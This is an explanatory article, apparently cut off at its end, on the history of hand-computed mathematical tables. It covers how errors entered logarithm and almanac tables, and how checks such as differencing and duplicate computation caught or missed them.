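# Error detection and checking methods in hand-computed mathematical tables

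## How mathematical tables were computed by hand, and where errors entered

A mathematical table lists values of a function, such as a square root, a logarithm or the position of the Moon, worked out in advance so that others can look them up instead of calculating them. Before electronic computers, people made these tables by hand, and a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate. A large table holds hundreds of thousands of figures, and a user usually can't tell when one is wrong. Table makers therefore developed several ways to catch mistakes before printing, but some mistakes got through all of them.

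Each value in a table is an entry, and the number used to look it up is the argument. A table is more useful the more time it saves. Ten-place square roots are more useful than squares, according to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Mathematical Table* (1911), because extracting a root takes longer than multiplying a number by itself. Dionysius Lardner's *The calculating engine* (1834), an article on Charles Babbage's planned table-making machine, lists the users of tables: surveyors, builders, miners and engineers, insurers who needed annuity tables, merchants who needed interest tables, and above all astronomers and navigators.

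A sailor could find his longitude from a table of the Moon's predicted distances from certain stars at stated Greenwich times. He measured the distance, found the corresponding Greenwich time in the table, and compared it with his local time. The Moon takes nearly two minutes to move one minute of arc against the stars, so a table entry wrong by one minute of arc would put a ship's calculated position at the equator off by about 27 nautical miles.

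Multiplying with a table of logarithms shows each step of a look-up. The common logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. To multiply 4813 by 11, the user of a seven-place table (one that prints seven decimals) finds .6824159 for 4813 and .0413927 for 11. He supplies the whole-number parts, 3 and 1, from the size of the numbers. The sum is 4.7238086. He then searches the table for the entry nearest to .7238086 and finds .7238085, the entry for 52943, which is the answer. The entries on either side differ by about 82 units in the seventh decimal, so he is unlikely to pick the wrong one.

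### Rounding errors, blunders and common errors

The sum in that example differs from the printed entry by 1 in the seventh decimal, although nobody has made a mistake. A last-place unit is one unit in the final decimal that a table prints, here 0.0000001. The Edinburgh table-maker Edward Sang computed the logarithm of 52943 to 28 places, and its decimals begin .72380 85468. Rounding this to .7238085 loses 0.47 of a last-place unit. Such a rounding error is unavoidable, but it never exceeds half a last-place unit if the computer rounds correctly. The entries for 4813 and 11 are too high by 0.38 and 0.15 of a unit, and these errors together raise the sum to .7238086.

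A blunder is a true mistake. Sang's 1872 letter, *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, traces one in the same logarithm to Adriaan Vlacq's ten-place table of 1628, which gives the last five decimals as 85868 instead of 85468, an error of 400 units in the tenth decimal place.

Later table-makers shortened Vlacq's figures. His misprint, cut to seven places, gives .7238086, which is one unit too high in the last place. Sang found this value in Sherwin's table of 1741 and in those of Taylor, Callet, Hutton, Babbage and Shortrede. An editor who checked Hutton against Callet at this entry would have found the same wrong figure in both. An error shared by two results that are supposed to check each other is called a common error. Adding the seven-place logarithms of 4813 and 11 also happens to give .7238086, so that test would have passed the wrong entry too.

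Table-makers widely reused Vlacq's figures because computing a large table afresh took years. Most of the early seven-place tables derive from his work (Roegel, 2011, *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*).

### Four organisations that computed tables

The British *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of predicted positions of the Sun, Moon, planets and stars, first appeared for the year 1767. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, designed it and directed a scattered group of computers. Above them were comparers, who checked two computers' results against each other and settled disagreements. *Mary Edwards* (Croarken, 2003) counts 35 computers between 1765 and 1811, including one woman, Mary Edwards, though far fewer worked at any one time. At its best, the group worked up to a decade ahead. According to *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and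 colleagues, 2025), the work seems to have suffered after Maskelyne died in 1811. An Act of 1818 put the almanac under new management.

In 1793 the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who directed the land-survey office in Paris (the Bureau du cadastre), received an order for new logarithmic and trigonometric tables. They had to use the decimal division of angles introduced with the metric system and be more accurate than any earlier tables. His staff finished around mid-1796, but the tables were never printed. He split the work among three groups. A few mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. A second group used the formulas to calculate starting values, wrote these on blank sheets, and checked the sheets once they were filled in. The third and largest group filled in the sheets using only addition and subtraction. Two separate teams each did all of the computing.

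Historians disagree about how many people computed de Prony's tables. De Prony wrote of 60 to 80 computers in 1801 and of 150 to 200 in 1832. *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* (De Mol and Durand-Richard, 2016) relays Babbage's account, which puts 70 or 80 in the third group alone. Roegel thinks there were probably never more than 20 or 25. He found every name that appears in the manuscript tables on the salary lists, and the list for the winter of 1796–97 shows 23 employees assigned to the work. He also calculates that computing some 400,000 values twice each, at 100 values per person per day over 500 days, would take 16 computers. The astronomer Lalande reported 15 in 1795. Roegel has no good explanation for de Prony's larger numbers, but the smaller figure is preferable because payroll records are better evidence than a director's recollection.

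The *Nautical Almanac* got a central office after 1831, later called H.M. Nautical Almanac Office. The New Zealand astronomer Leslie John Comrie was its superintendent from 1930 to 1936. Columbia University's *L.J. Comrie* repeats a description of retired Cornish clergymen computing the almanac from dog-eared seven-figure logarithm tables when he arrived in the mid-1920s. Comrie brought in desk calculating machines. In 1929 he also rented punched-card machines, which add numbers stored as holes in cards, to sum the terms of the Moon's motion. He put the cost at under £1,500, against an estimated £6,000 by hand.

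The office was small when Donald Sadler, who later succeeded Comrie, joined in October 1930. In his memoir, *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (2008), he recalls three permanent staff besides the superintendent, a vacant post that he filled, and a number of temporary workers, most of them women.

The Mathematical Tables Project in New York, which ran from 1938 to 1946, was much larger. It began under the Works Projects Administration, the federal agency that found work for the unemployed. The physicist Arnold Lowan led it, and Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics, was its chief mathematician. According to *Prehistory*, a history by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the project employed about 450 people at its height and produced 37 volumes of tables, including trigonometric functions, exponentials and logarithms.

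Most of the human computers at the Mathematical Tables Project had little schooling in arithmetic. Blanch's planning committee gave them worksheets and grouped the workers by operation. Most only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people divided. Since many did not understand negative numbers, they wrote in black and red pencil. According to a sign on the wall, black and black made black, red and red made red, and any mixed pair went to another group.

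### From formula to printed page

Sadler's first job for the almanac illustrates the whole process. He had to prepare the hourly positions of the Moon for 1935, including its right ascension, the celestial counterpart of longitude, to a hundredth of a second of time. One entry, for example, would be for five o'clock in the morning on some day that year.

The work starts from a formula or from older tables based on one. For the Moon, the office used tables by the astronomer E. W. Brown, from which a computer took one value for each of many periodic terms and added them up. A wrong formula or constant makes every entry that depends on it wrong, often by a similar amount, so that no single entry looks odd beside its neighbours. Sadler and a colleague found quite a number of errors in the source tables for the Sun and planets.

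Until 1925 astronomers began the day at noon, and the source tables still used that convention afterward. Human computers who had to correct for the twelve-hour difference sometimes applied the correction with the wrong sign, despite elaborate warnings.

The computer next works out the pivotal values, which are entries calculated directly from the formula at wide intervals. For the Moon these were the positions at midnight and noon of each day, which the office calculated with logarithms. A computer might copy a figure wrongly from the logarithm table or forget to carry a 1. One wrong pivotal value introduces errors into at least the eleven hourly entries on either side of it. The office tested the pivotal values by differencing, which means subtracting each value from the next and looking for irregularities in the differences.

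Subtabulation means filling in the entries between the pivotal values. Sadler used auxiliary tables to find the last digits of the Moon's advance in each hour, and he could deduce the other digits because the advance changes very evenly. He converted the advance into minutes and seconds in his head and added it to the entry for the previous hour. He writes that the office showed him what to do but not why.

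Each entry is computed from the one before, so an addition error carries into the entries that follow. If the computer drops a tenth of a second at three o'clock, every entry from then until noon is 0.10 seconds too small, and the error shows at noon, when the running total doesn't match the pivotal value. If he makes an equal and opposite error at nine o'clock, the total at noon matches exactly and the check misses six wrong entries. Sadler calls exact agreement at midnight and noon an essential check, but an insufficient guarantee against errors that cancel.

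Rounding errors accumulate over a long run of additions, so careful offices carried more figures than they meant to print. De Prony's 1794 plan was to compute sines to 25 places and print 22, and to compute the logarithms of sines to 15 places and print 12. Carrying too few extra figures, or rounding up the last figure when it should have stayed the same, leaves an entry wrong by about one unit in the last place. These errors are the hardest to notice because they are barely larger than the rounding errors that every table contains.

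In most offices, someone then made a fair copy of the figures for the printer. Copyists swapped digits, writing 5.31 for 5.13, skipped lines, and misread one computer's 1 as a 7. H.M. Nautical Almanac Office avoided this step for the Moon by having the computer write his results directly on the sheets that went to the printer. Any mistakes then had to be erased from those sheets. Sadler, who had to make many such corrections at first, found that erasing and replacing figures caused further errors. Junior staff also made printer's copy by tearing up the printed output of adding machines and pasting it down, which avoided recopying those figures by hand.

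At the printing works, a compositor set each figure as a separate piece of metal type. He could pick up the wrong piece, and loose type could drop out or shift after someone had read the proofs. In 1811 Ladislaus Chernac published the prime divisors of numbers up to 1,020,000, on 1,020 pages. Johann Burckhardt, who made his own factor table, found 38 errors in Chernac's. Nine were Chernac's own, and the other 29 came from type that slipped in the printing, according to Encyclopedia Britannica. Burckhardt thought the table very accurate, and Chernac did not need the long columns of running additions that could introduce errors into tables of logarithms, so printing probably caused a smaller share of the errors in those tables.

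From the early nineteenth century, many printers cast the finished page as a stereotype plate, a single piece of metal that kept the figures from slipping. The plate also preserved any remaining mistakes until someone noticed them and had it altered. Errors in a table of logarithms could last much longer than those in an almanac, because the table could stay in print for generations. Babbage compiled his logarithms of 1827 from the tables of Callet, Hutton, Vega, Vlacq and others. According to Roegel, the editions up to 1889 each corrected errors in the previous ones on the original plates. The 1841 issue still had Vlacq's misprint, by then 213 years old, in the entry for 52943.

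## Checking a table by its differences

Anyone who subtracted neighbouring entries in Vlacq's ten-place table could have found his misprint at 52943. Near that number, each logarithm exceeds the one before it by about 82,030 units in the tenth decimal, and this difference shrinks by one or two units from each entry to the next. The misprint adds 400 units to the difference between the entries for 52942 and 52943 and takes 400 from the next, so the error can be found without calculating the correct logarithm.

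Differencing checks a table by repeated subtraction. Subtracting each entry from the next gives the first differences, subtracting each of those from the next gives the second differences, and so on. H.M. Nautical Almanac Office also used the method to test its pivotal values. Miller, who worked at the Scientific Computing Service, Comrie's firm in London, called it probably the best-known check for tables with equally spaced arguments in *Checking by Differences—I* (1950), but he did not think that anyone had fully set out its details and pitfalls in print.

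### Why high differences shrink

The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have first differences 3, 5, 7, 9, second differences 2, 2, 2, and third differences of zero. Every polynomial, meaning a sum of whole-number powers of x with fixed multipliers, follows a similar pattern. Subtracting neighbouring values cancels the highest power and leaves a polynomial one degree lower. After n rounds, a polynomial of degree n is reduced to a constant, so its n-th differences are all equal and its higher differences are all zero.

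Logarithms and sines are not polynomials, but a low-degree polynomial matches them closely over a short stretch of a table, so their high-order differences are close to zero. For common logarithms of whole numbers, the p-th difference near N is about 0.4343 × (p−1)!/N^p, ignoring its sign. In a five-place table near N = 20, this is about 2,170 last-place units for the first difference, 109 for the second, 11 for the third, 1.6 for the fourth, 0.3 for the fifth and less than a tenth for the sixth. Any sizeable sixth difference in such a table must come from rounding or from a blunder.

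Whether successive differences keep shrinking depends on the interval between arguments. In this example, the (p+1)-th difference is roughly p/N times the p-th, so near N = 5 the differences stop shrinking after the fifth and then grow. A narrower interval prevents this, because halving the interval divides the p-th difference by about 2^p.

### One wrong entry

Differencing uses only subtraction, so the differences of a faulty table equal those of the correct table plus those of the errors. If one entry is wrong by e, the column of errors reads 0, 0, 0, e, 0, 0, 0. Its first differences are e and −e, with zeros on both sides, and its second differences are e, −2e and e. Further rounds continue the pattern:

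| Order of difference | Multiples of e in successive differences |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | +1, −2, +1 |
| 3 | +1, −3, +3, −1 |
| 4 | +1, −4, +6, −4, +1 |
| 5 | +1, −5, +10, −10, +5, −1 |
| 6 | +1, −6, +15, −20, +15, −6, +1 |

These multipliers are the binomial coefficients, the numbers in Pascal's triangle, with alternating signs. In the p-th differences their sizes are C(p,r) = p!/(r!(p−r)!), where r runs from 0 to p. The function's own differences shrink with each order while the effect of the blunder grows, reaching 20 times e in the sixth differences. In even orders the wrong entry is level with the largest difference, and in odd orders it is halfway between the two largest, which are equal in size and opposite in sign.

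Miller worked an example from a five-place table of logarithms in which the entry for 19 is 1.27857. The differences below are in units of the fifth decimal.

| N | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1.20412 | 1.23045 | 1.25527 | 1.27857 | 1.30103 | 1.32222 | 1.34242 | 1.36173 | 1.38021 |

| Order of difference | Successive differences |
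|---|---|
| 1 | 2633, 2482, 2330, 2246, 2119, 2020, 1931, 1848 |
| 2 | −151, −152, −84, −127, −99, −89, −83 |
| 3 | −1, +68, −43, +28, +10, +6 |
| 4 | +69, −111, +71, −18, −4 |
| 5 | −180, +182, −89, +14 |

The first differences fall steadily, so a quick reader might see nothing wrong. The second differences should also change smoothly, but they jump from −152 to −84 and back to −127. The function itself contributes about a third of a unit or less to the fifth differences, so their values of −180, +182, −89 and +14 come almost entirely from errors in the table. The first three are close to the ratio −10 : +10 : −5, which matches the middle of the pattern for a single blunder. The values −180 and +182 lie on either side of the entry for 19.

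To find the size of the blunder, Miller added several differences together so that their rounding errors would partly cancel. The multipliers sum to 10 + 10 + 5 = 25, and the differences, ignoring signs, sum to 180 + 182 + 89 = 451. Since 451/25 = 18.04, the correction is 18 units. Because 19 is the later entry of the pair 18 and 19, a blunder of +e there would make the first of the two large differences +10e. That difference is −180, so the entry is too low, and the right value is 1.27857 + 0.00018 = 1.27875.

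He then repeated the estimate two orders higher. Dividing the largest seventh difference, 633 units, by its multiplier, 35, again gives 18 to the nearest unit. Miller took agreement between successive orders as the sign that the function no longer affects the estimate. The size of the correction also suggests that the error came from swapping two neighbouring digits, here 75 to 57, because such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of nine in the place of the second digit.

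A computer might instead ignore the doubtful entry and interpolate a new one from its neighbours with Lagrange's formula, which passes a polynomial through the chosen points. Interpolating from p points assumes that the p-th difference is zero, so this gives exactly the same answer as Miller's method and is not a separate check.

### Telling a blunder from rounding

An 18-unit blunder is easy to find, but a blunder of one or two units is hard to tell apart from the rounding errors of its neighbours. Miller credited C. R. G. Cosens with giving the two kinds of error separate names, and showed that rounding disturbs the differences even of a polynomial. The function 10x(x−1), tabulated at intervals of 0.1 in x, has a constant second difference of exactly 0.2. When the table is rounded to whole numbers, its second differences repeat the cycle 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, which averages 0.2.

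Rounding errors have a larger effect on higher-order differences. Miller's correct five-place table of the logarithms of 10 to 30 has a tenth difference of −153 at 23, where the tenth difference of the exact logarithms is less than a thousandth of a unit. The large values come in groups, with alternating signs and a peak in the middle, so a chance run of rounding errors can look like a small blunder.

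Rounding errors produce the largest differences when they alternate between +½ and −½ of a unit in the last place. Their first differences then alternate between −1 and +1, and each further round of differencing doubles their size because it subtracts a number from its opposite. The largest p-th difference that rounding alone can produce is therefore 2^(p−1) units, which is 32 at the sixth order and 512 at the tenth. Any larger difference proves that the table contains a blunder, provided that the function's own differences are negligible and the subtractions are correct.

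Rounding errors almost never combine to reach the ceiling, so a computer who checked only differences above it would miss many small blunders. From his experience of differencing many tables, Comrie settled on lower limits that about one ordinary difference in a hundred exceeds: 3 for third differences, 6 for fourth, 12 for fifth, 22 for sixth, 80 for eighth and 300 for tenth.

The exact chances are harder to calculate. Lowan, who led the Mathematical Tables Project, published a paper with Jack Laderman in 1939 on the distribution of these errors. Blanch (1954) cites it in *On modified divided differences. II*. Miller's probabilities support Comrie's experience. Rounding alone produces a sixth difference of 22 or more with probability 0.0079, and an eighth difference of 80 or more with probability 0.0099. For the tenth difference, A. van Wijngaarden and W. L. Scheen in Amsterdam independently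 calculated a one per cent limit of 303, compared with Comrie's 300.

| Order | Largest difference that rounding can cause | Comrie's limit | Multiplier of the blunder at its largest | Largest blunder that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 32 | 22 | 20 | 2.70 |
| 8 | 128 | 80 | 70 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 512 | 300 | 252 | 3.56 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 1,100 | 924 | 3.93 |

All the figures in the table are in last-place units except the multipliers. The fourth column shows how well Comrie's limits work. A blunder of one unit changes a sixth difference by about 20, in addition to the effect of rounding errors. The limit is 22, so such a blunder will often pass. A blunder of two units changes the difference by about 40 and will nearly always push it past the limit. The other orders give much the same result, so differencing a finished table reliably finds errors of two or more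 units, but not errors of one.

The last column uses the higher ceiling instead of Comrie's limit, and answers a stricter question: how large can a blunder be and still escape with certainty of nothing but bad luck? Take an even order 2k, for which the middle multiplier is C(2k,k) and all the multipliers together add up to 4^k, ignoring signs. A blunder e contributes C(2k,k) × e to the difference level with it. In the worst case every neighbouring entry has a rounding error of half a unit that works against the blunder, and together these take away ½(4^k − C(2k,k)). The blunder escapes if the result does not exceed the ceiling, ½ × 4^k. Solving for e gives

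e = 4^k / C(2k,k) − ½.

This is 1.5 units at the second order and 3.56 at the tenth. Here e is the entry's total distance from the true value, including rounding error.

The bound rises with the order because going up two orders multiplies the largest effect of rounding by four but the middle coefficient by less than four (from 70 to 252, for instance, between the eighth and tenth). The middle coefficient falls from half of the total at the second order to about a quarter at the tenth. More differencing helps only by removing the function itself. Once the function's own differences are negligible, further differencing makes small blunders harder to see. Miller advised differencing up to the order at which the signs in a sound part of the table stop following a regular pattern.

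Comrie's limits also create extra work. In a table of 10,000 entries, about 100 differences of a given order exceed the limit even if every entry is right, and someone has to decide whether each comes from rounding or from a small blunder. This is easy for an office that still has its working sheets, because they contain figures beyond the last printed decimal. The computer uses these figures to find the actual rounding errors and check whether they account for the size and sign of the suspicious difference. A person who has only the printed table would need to recompute the entries, which may be too much work. In that case, Miller suggested using the ceiling and making a weaker claim, for example that the eighth differences rule out any isolated error of 3.2 units or more in the last figure.

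It is better to difference the working values before rounding them. With two extra figures, the rounding errors are a hundred times smaller, so the largest blunder that can escape the tenth differences falls from 3.56 units of the printed table to 0.0356. The computer can then set a generous limit, such as two or three times the ceiling, and ignore marginal cases without missing any blunder large enough to matter. This check covers only the working values, so the office has to catch later mistakes in rounding or copying by proofreading or by differencing the page proofs.

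In Vlacq's ten-place table, the second differences around the misprint are about +400, −800 and +400, where they should be −1 or −2. After later table-makers cut the entry to seven places, it differs from the true logarithm by only 0.53 of a unit in the seventh place. A correctly rounded entry can be wrong by 0.50, so differencing the seven-place tables could not single out the misprint. An editor who took figures from Vlacq therefore had to difference them before shortening them.

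Entries at the ends of a table also need extra care. The last entry affects only one sixth difference, with a multiplier of 1 instead of 20, so a blunder of 20 units there can stay below Comrie's limit. A computer can avoid this by calculating a few entries beyond each end of the printed table.

### Neighbouring blunders

All the limits above assume that a blunder stands alone. Vlacq's table also contains a pair of wrong entries side by side. Roegel (2012), in *Introduction to Chinese and Japanese tables of logarithms*, lists them among the errors that reappear in Chinese tables of about 1721:

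| Number | Printed logarithm | Correct logarithm | Error in the tenth decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57628 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335475 | +400 |
| 57629 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606410836 | −400 |

The eighth decimal is wrong in both entries. One has an 8 in place of a 4 and the other a 4 in place of an 8, as if the two figures had been swapped between lines. A compositor or copyist could easily make this mistake, but we cannot tell from the figures alone who did.

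The two printed entries differ by 74,561 units when they should differ by 75,361. The first differences around them are wrong by +400, −800 and +400, and the second differences by +400, −1200, +1200 and −400. A single blunder would produce these same patterns in the second and third differences. In even-order differences a single blunder gives one largest error, so a computer who finds two equal and opposite peaks there has reason to suspect two neighbouring entries.

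Opposite errors in neighbouring entries are easy to find because they reinforce each other in the differences, but equal errors partly cancel. Two equal errors change the sixth differences by the error multiplied by 1, −5, 9, −5, −5, 9, −5 and 1. The largest multiple is therefore 9, compared with 20 for a single error, and the pattern has two peaks separated by smaller values. If two neighbouring entries were both wrong by two units in the same direction, the effect would fall within Comrie's limit of 22 unless rounding happened to add to it.

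Miller planned a second part on coupled blunders, mistakes that a computer makes while differencing, and tables with unequally spaced arguments. A search found only Part I, so the second part may never have been published.

### Errors that leave smooth differences

Differences of any order cannot reveal an error that is the same in every entry, because subtraction removes it. Abraham de Moivre's 1730 table gives the logarithms of 10!, 20!, 30! and so on up to 900! to 14 decimals. His logarithm of 10! begins 6.55977, but it should begin 6.55976. Gélinas (2017), in *Original proofs of Stirling's series for log(n!)*, compared the table with the corrected one that de Moivre printed later. He found the extra unit in the fifth decimal in every entry he compared, from 10! to 200!. The corresponding first differences are right wherever no other error interferes. For example, the difference between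 the entries for 10! and 20! is 11.82636 in both versions.

Gélinas suggests that de Moivre added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in turn, so that one early mistake entered every later sum. A few days after the book came out, James Stirling wrote to tell him about errors past the fifth decimal and sent him a series for calculating log n! directly. A single value from such a formula is enough to expose a constant error, because it doesn't depend on the running total.

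Another slip starts at 80!, where a 1 replaces a 7 in the seventh decimal and makes every later sum too low by 6 units in that place. An error that starts partway down a table and then stays makes one first difference wrong, and it spreads through the higher differences as a single wrong entry would, one order later. But de Moivre's arguments were ten apart, too far for the differences to shrink quickly. Around 80!, the correct sixth difference is about 0.0035, and the slip changes it by only 0.000006, so a computer who stopped at the sixth differences would not have noticed it.

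Subtabulation can produce smooth errors of another kind. Suppose a computer fills in the entries between two pivotal values ten steps apart by repeated addition, starting from a first difference and a constant second difference. If his starting first difference is one unit too large, the entries are too high by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units. These errors grow linearly, so they do not affect the second differences. If instead the constant second difference is one unit too large, the nth entry is too high by n(n−1)/2, which gives errors of 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36 and 45. These errors are quadratic in n, so they do not show up in the third differences.

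In general, a wrong starting difference of order k adds a polynomial of degree k to the table, which vanishes in differences of any higher order. Differencing the entries between pivotal values therefore cannot serve as the check. The computer has to continue the additions to the next pivotal value and compare the result with it. In the two examples, the results would be off by 10 and 45 units.

Sheppard used this check in *A Method for Extending the Accuracy of certain Mathematical Tables*, which he read in December 1899. He wanted the tangent of ½πx to nine places for every 0.01 in x, but he had nine-place values only for every 0.1. He used a seven-place table to calculate the ten increments between x = 0.30 and x = 0.40. Their sum, 0.219143147, matched the total required by the accurate values at the two ends, after a small adjustment that his method requires, so he accepted the increments.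 If the totals had disagreed, he would have inspected the differences to find the faulty increment.

Sheppard warned that the entries may drift from their true values and return to them before the next accurate value. He therefore wanted the possible error in each increment to be much smaller than the error allowed in the table. If each increment may be wrong by a tenth of a unit in the seventh place, then after five steps the entry may be wrong by half a unit, which is no better than the seven-place table he started from. He thought this mattered little in practice, since independent errors tend to balance, but that reasoning does not cover one blunder that cancels another.

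Sadler's check at noon misses two cancelling slips of 0.10 seconds in the Moon's hourly positions, but differencing catches them. Each slip is ten units in the table's last place and produces fourth differences of up to 30 units, above Comrie's limit of 6. Differencing misses a wrong starting difference, but the noon check catches it, so an office that filled in entries by addition needed both checks.

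### Differencing by machine

Taking sixth differences by hand requires six subtractions per entry, or about 60,000 for a table of 10,000 entries, and the computer can make a mistake in any of them. A desk calculating machine reduces the work but does not remove the risk. Miller noted that a computer may write an entry correctly and then set it wrongly on the machine. The differences then show the pattern of a blunder at a correct entry.

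Comrie looked for commercial machines that could do the whole job. Babbage had designed his difference engine to build tables by repeatedly adding differences. According to Columbia University, Comrie reported in 1933 that the National company had accidentally made such an engine when it built an accounting machine for businesses. The machine had six registers, each able to hold a running total. *Scientific Computing in Great Britain* (1946) reports that British research establishments had fifteen National machines by then, several times as many as similar users in the United States, where the machine came from.

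American table-makers used other models. Laderman and Abramowitz (1946), in *Application of Machines to Differencing of Tables*, describe a Sundstrand accounting machine that calculates and prints all the differences up to the eighth for 12-digit entries. For people with only ordinary machines, they mention a way to calculate the n-th difference with binomial coefficients. The sixth difference, for example, is the sum of seven neighbouring entries multiplied by 1, −6, 15, −20, 15, −6 and 1, so a person can calculate it without writing down the lower-order differences.

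Gertrude Blanch described a faster method at a conference in August 1948, in a talk published in IBM's *Proceedings Scientific Computation Forum 1948* (1950). Her colleague Everett Yowell had wired IBM's Type 405 accounting machine to take sixth differences directly, following Comrie's procedure for the National machine. The 405 holds the latest entry and its first six differences as seven totals. It adds the latest entry and its first five differences to predict the next entry, assuming the fifth difference does not change. It then reads the actual next entry from a punched card and subtracts the predicted value to get the sixth difference.

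The machine performs one step per card, and a full cycle takes eight steps. An operator therefore put seven blank cards behind every card that held an entry, and later reused the blanks. Blanch recommended differencing at several stages of a calculation, not only at the end. If the sixth differences were small everywhere except in one place, the computer could recognise the pattern and pull out the card with the wrong entry.

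Milton Abramowitz, who had asked Yowell to design the wiring, estimated that the 405 was about four times as fast as the National, Burroughs or Sundstrand machines. His estimate left out the time to punch the cards, but an office could reuse the cards for later calculations. The astronomer Paul Herget pointed out that, with this wiring, a missed step would leave the eight-step cycle out of phase with the cards. He suggested a control punch on each entry's card to restart the cycle.

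In the same IBM volume, Frank Verzuh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a method of differencing on the Type 602 calculating punch, which he had used to look for errors in a table of x tanh x. The method needs no blank cards and produces about 1,500 differences an hour. To check the subtractions, the 602 rebuilds each entry by adding its differences back to the previous entry and that entry's differences. Another machine then compares the result with the original entry and prints an asterisk if they disagree. Agreement shows that the subtractions were right, but not that the entry is correct, because a wrong entry would also match its rebuilt value.

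To show what errors look like, Verzuh printed 19 entries with their differences up to the fourth, and wrote that the two errors, at the fourth and eleventh entries, were quite evident. Around the eleventh entry, the fourth differences are 1011, −4048, 6077, −4070, 1047, −25 and 8. A blunder of 1,012 units accounts for 1012, −4048, 6072, −4048 and 1012. Subtracting these leaves −1, 0, 5, −22, 35, −25 and 8. The last five numbers are close to 6, −24, 36, −24 and 6, the pattern that a blunder of 6 units in the thirteenth entry would produce. The table therefore seems to contain a third error that Verzuh did not mention, mostly hidden by the large blunder two lines above. Miller's procedure guards against this by removing every blunder that exceeds the ceiling and then examining the remaining differences again with the lower limit.

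## Computing the same table twice

In duplicate computation, two people calculate every entry separately and someone compares their results. Differencing could not reveal the error in de Moivre's running total of logarithms, but a second person adding the same logarithms would probably have reached a different total at 10!, which would have exposed the disagreement. The entries do not have to change smoothly, so the method works where differencing is weak: on widely spaced arguments, at the ends of a table, and on errors of a single last-place unit. It doubles the labour, and it fails wherever both people arrive at the same wrong value.

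### Two computers and a comparer

Maskelyne used this method for the *Nautical Almanac*. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, he had settled the layout and contents within months of arriving at Greenwich in March 1765, and the data for 1767 were ready to print by the end of 1766. Colonial Williamsburg, a history museum in Virginia, says that two computers prepared the first six months of a year and two more prepared the last six, with a comparer over them.

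More detail survives from the 1790s in Maskelyne's working diary, now in the *Papers of Nevil Maskelyne* at Cambridge University Library. He sent each computer stationery, blank tables, and instructions for calculating and writing up the results. He also lent them the necessary books, because few could afford them. The computers worked at home, some of them hundreds of miles apart, so they had little chance to copy each other's work or compare results early. Both copies of a month's tables then went to the comparer, who looked for discrepancies and redid the calculation where necessary. Maskelyne kept notes on each computer's errors, methods, ability and punctuality.

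Maskelyne also drew up tables showing who computed and who compared each month, so that no two people would work as a pair twice in a year. Twelve months of different pairs required at least six computers, since five people can form only ten pairs. The rule cannot have held strictly in every year. After 1797 Mary Edwards again computed a full year of tables, which would have required twelve different partners. But the accounts from that period never cover more than eight people at once, including the comparer, according to Cambridge University Library's catalogue entry for Maskelyne's ledger, *Account book for computers and comparers, 1766* (2005).

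A computer earned £70 for the 1767 almanac. In 1773 the rate was £6 5s for each month of tables, or £75 for a full year. During the Napoleonic Wars it rose to £225, and the comparer earned £250. At these later rates, two computers and a comparer cost £700 per almanac, about three times as much as one unchecked computation.

Payment by the month also gave computers a reason to cheat. Two people who each computed half of a month's tables and swapped results would both earn full pay for half the work. The comparer would find unusually few disagreements, so their tables would look better than honest work. By later accounts, Joseph Keech and Reuben Robbins copied from each other around 1770. The details are uncertain, but the ledger has accounts with both men from 1768 to 1778, so if they did cheat then, it did not permanently end their employment.

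Maskelyne could choose which names to pair, but from Greenwich he could not see who did the arithmetic. According to Colonial Williamsburg, Mary Edwards did nearly all the computing for which he had hired her husband John in 1773. John died in 1784, but the ledger has an account in his name until 1790. Mary's daughters later helped her as well. This need not have made the tables worse, because the Edwards household still worked apart from the other computer. Contact between two households computing the same month would have weakened the check.

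### De Prony's two manuscripts

Roegel places the work of de Prony's two teams at the Palais Bourbon in Paris, where the Bureau du cadastre had its offices, so distance would not have kept them from copying each other. They nevertheless produced two manuscripts, neither of them a copy of the other.

A contemporary report that Roegel cites describes 15 computers together producing 600 results a day. At that rate, 400,000 values would take about 670 working days, which fits the period from late 1793 to mid-1796. Computing them all twice would take over 1,300 days, which is too long. The 600 may therefore have been finished results, each computed twice. In that case each person produced about 80 values a day, close to the 100 that Roegel assumes.

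The second manuscript was expensive. Roegel estimates that there were 16 computers in all, which would put eight on it. A computer earned 3,750 francs a year in the winter of 1795–96, so eight would have cost 30,000 francs a year, two and a half times de Prony's salary.

The bureau used other checks besides duplication. Babbage wrote in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that the second group could verify the third group's additions without repeating them all. One such check is to compare the end of a run of additions with the next starting value, as Sadler did at noon. Babbage also reported that nine-tenths of the third group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that these people usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

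Two teams that add and subtract correctly can still disagree if nobody has told them how to treat the last figure. Suppose one team cuts off the figures beyond the last place of each difference while the other rounds them. The first team loses about half a unit in that place per addition on average, so after 100 additions the totals differ by about 50 units. Roegel concludes that de Prony's scheme left many such details unspecified, and that de Prony probably noticed only when it was too late.

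Errors also remained in the finished manuscripts. Roegel records some in the tables of sines and in the logarithms of sines and tangents, and the French army's geographical service later corrected the logarithms of numbers. Few people had looked for errors in the meantime, and very little had been written about the tables before Roegel's 2011 study, apart from a thirty-page description by the French engineer Lefort in 1858.

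### How many errors pass the comparison

A simple calculation shows how much protection a second computation can give. Suppose that each computer gets a share p of the entries wrong, and that when both get the same entry wrong, their wrong values coincide with chance m. If one computer's mistake does not make the other's more likely, both are wrong on a share p² of the entries, and the comparer misses p²m. Now add a shared cause, such as a misprint in a book that both computers use, which gives both the same wrong value on a share c of the entries. The comparer misses all of these, so

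undetected share ≈ p²m + c.

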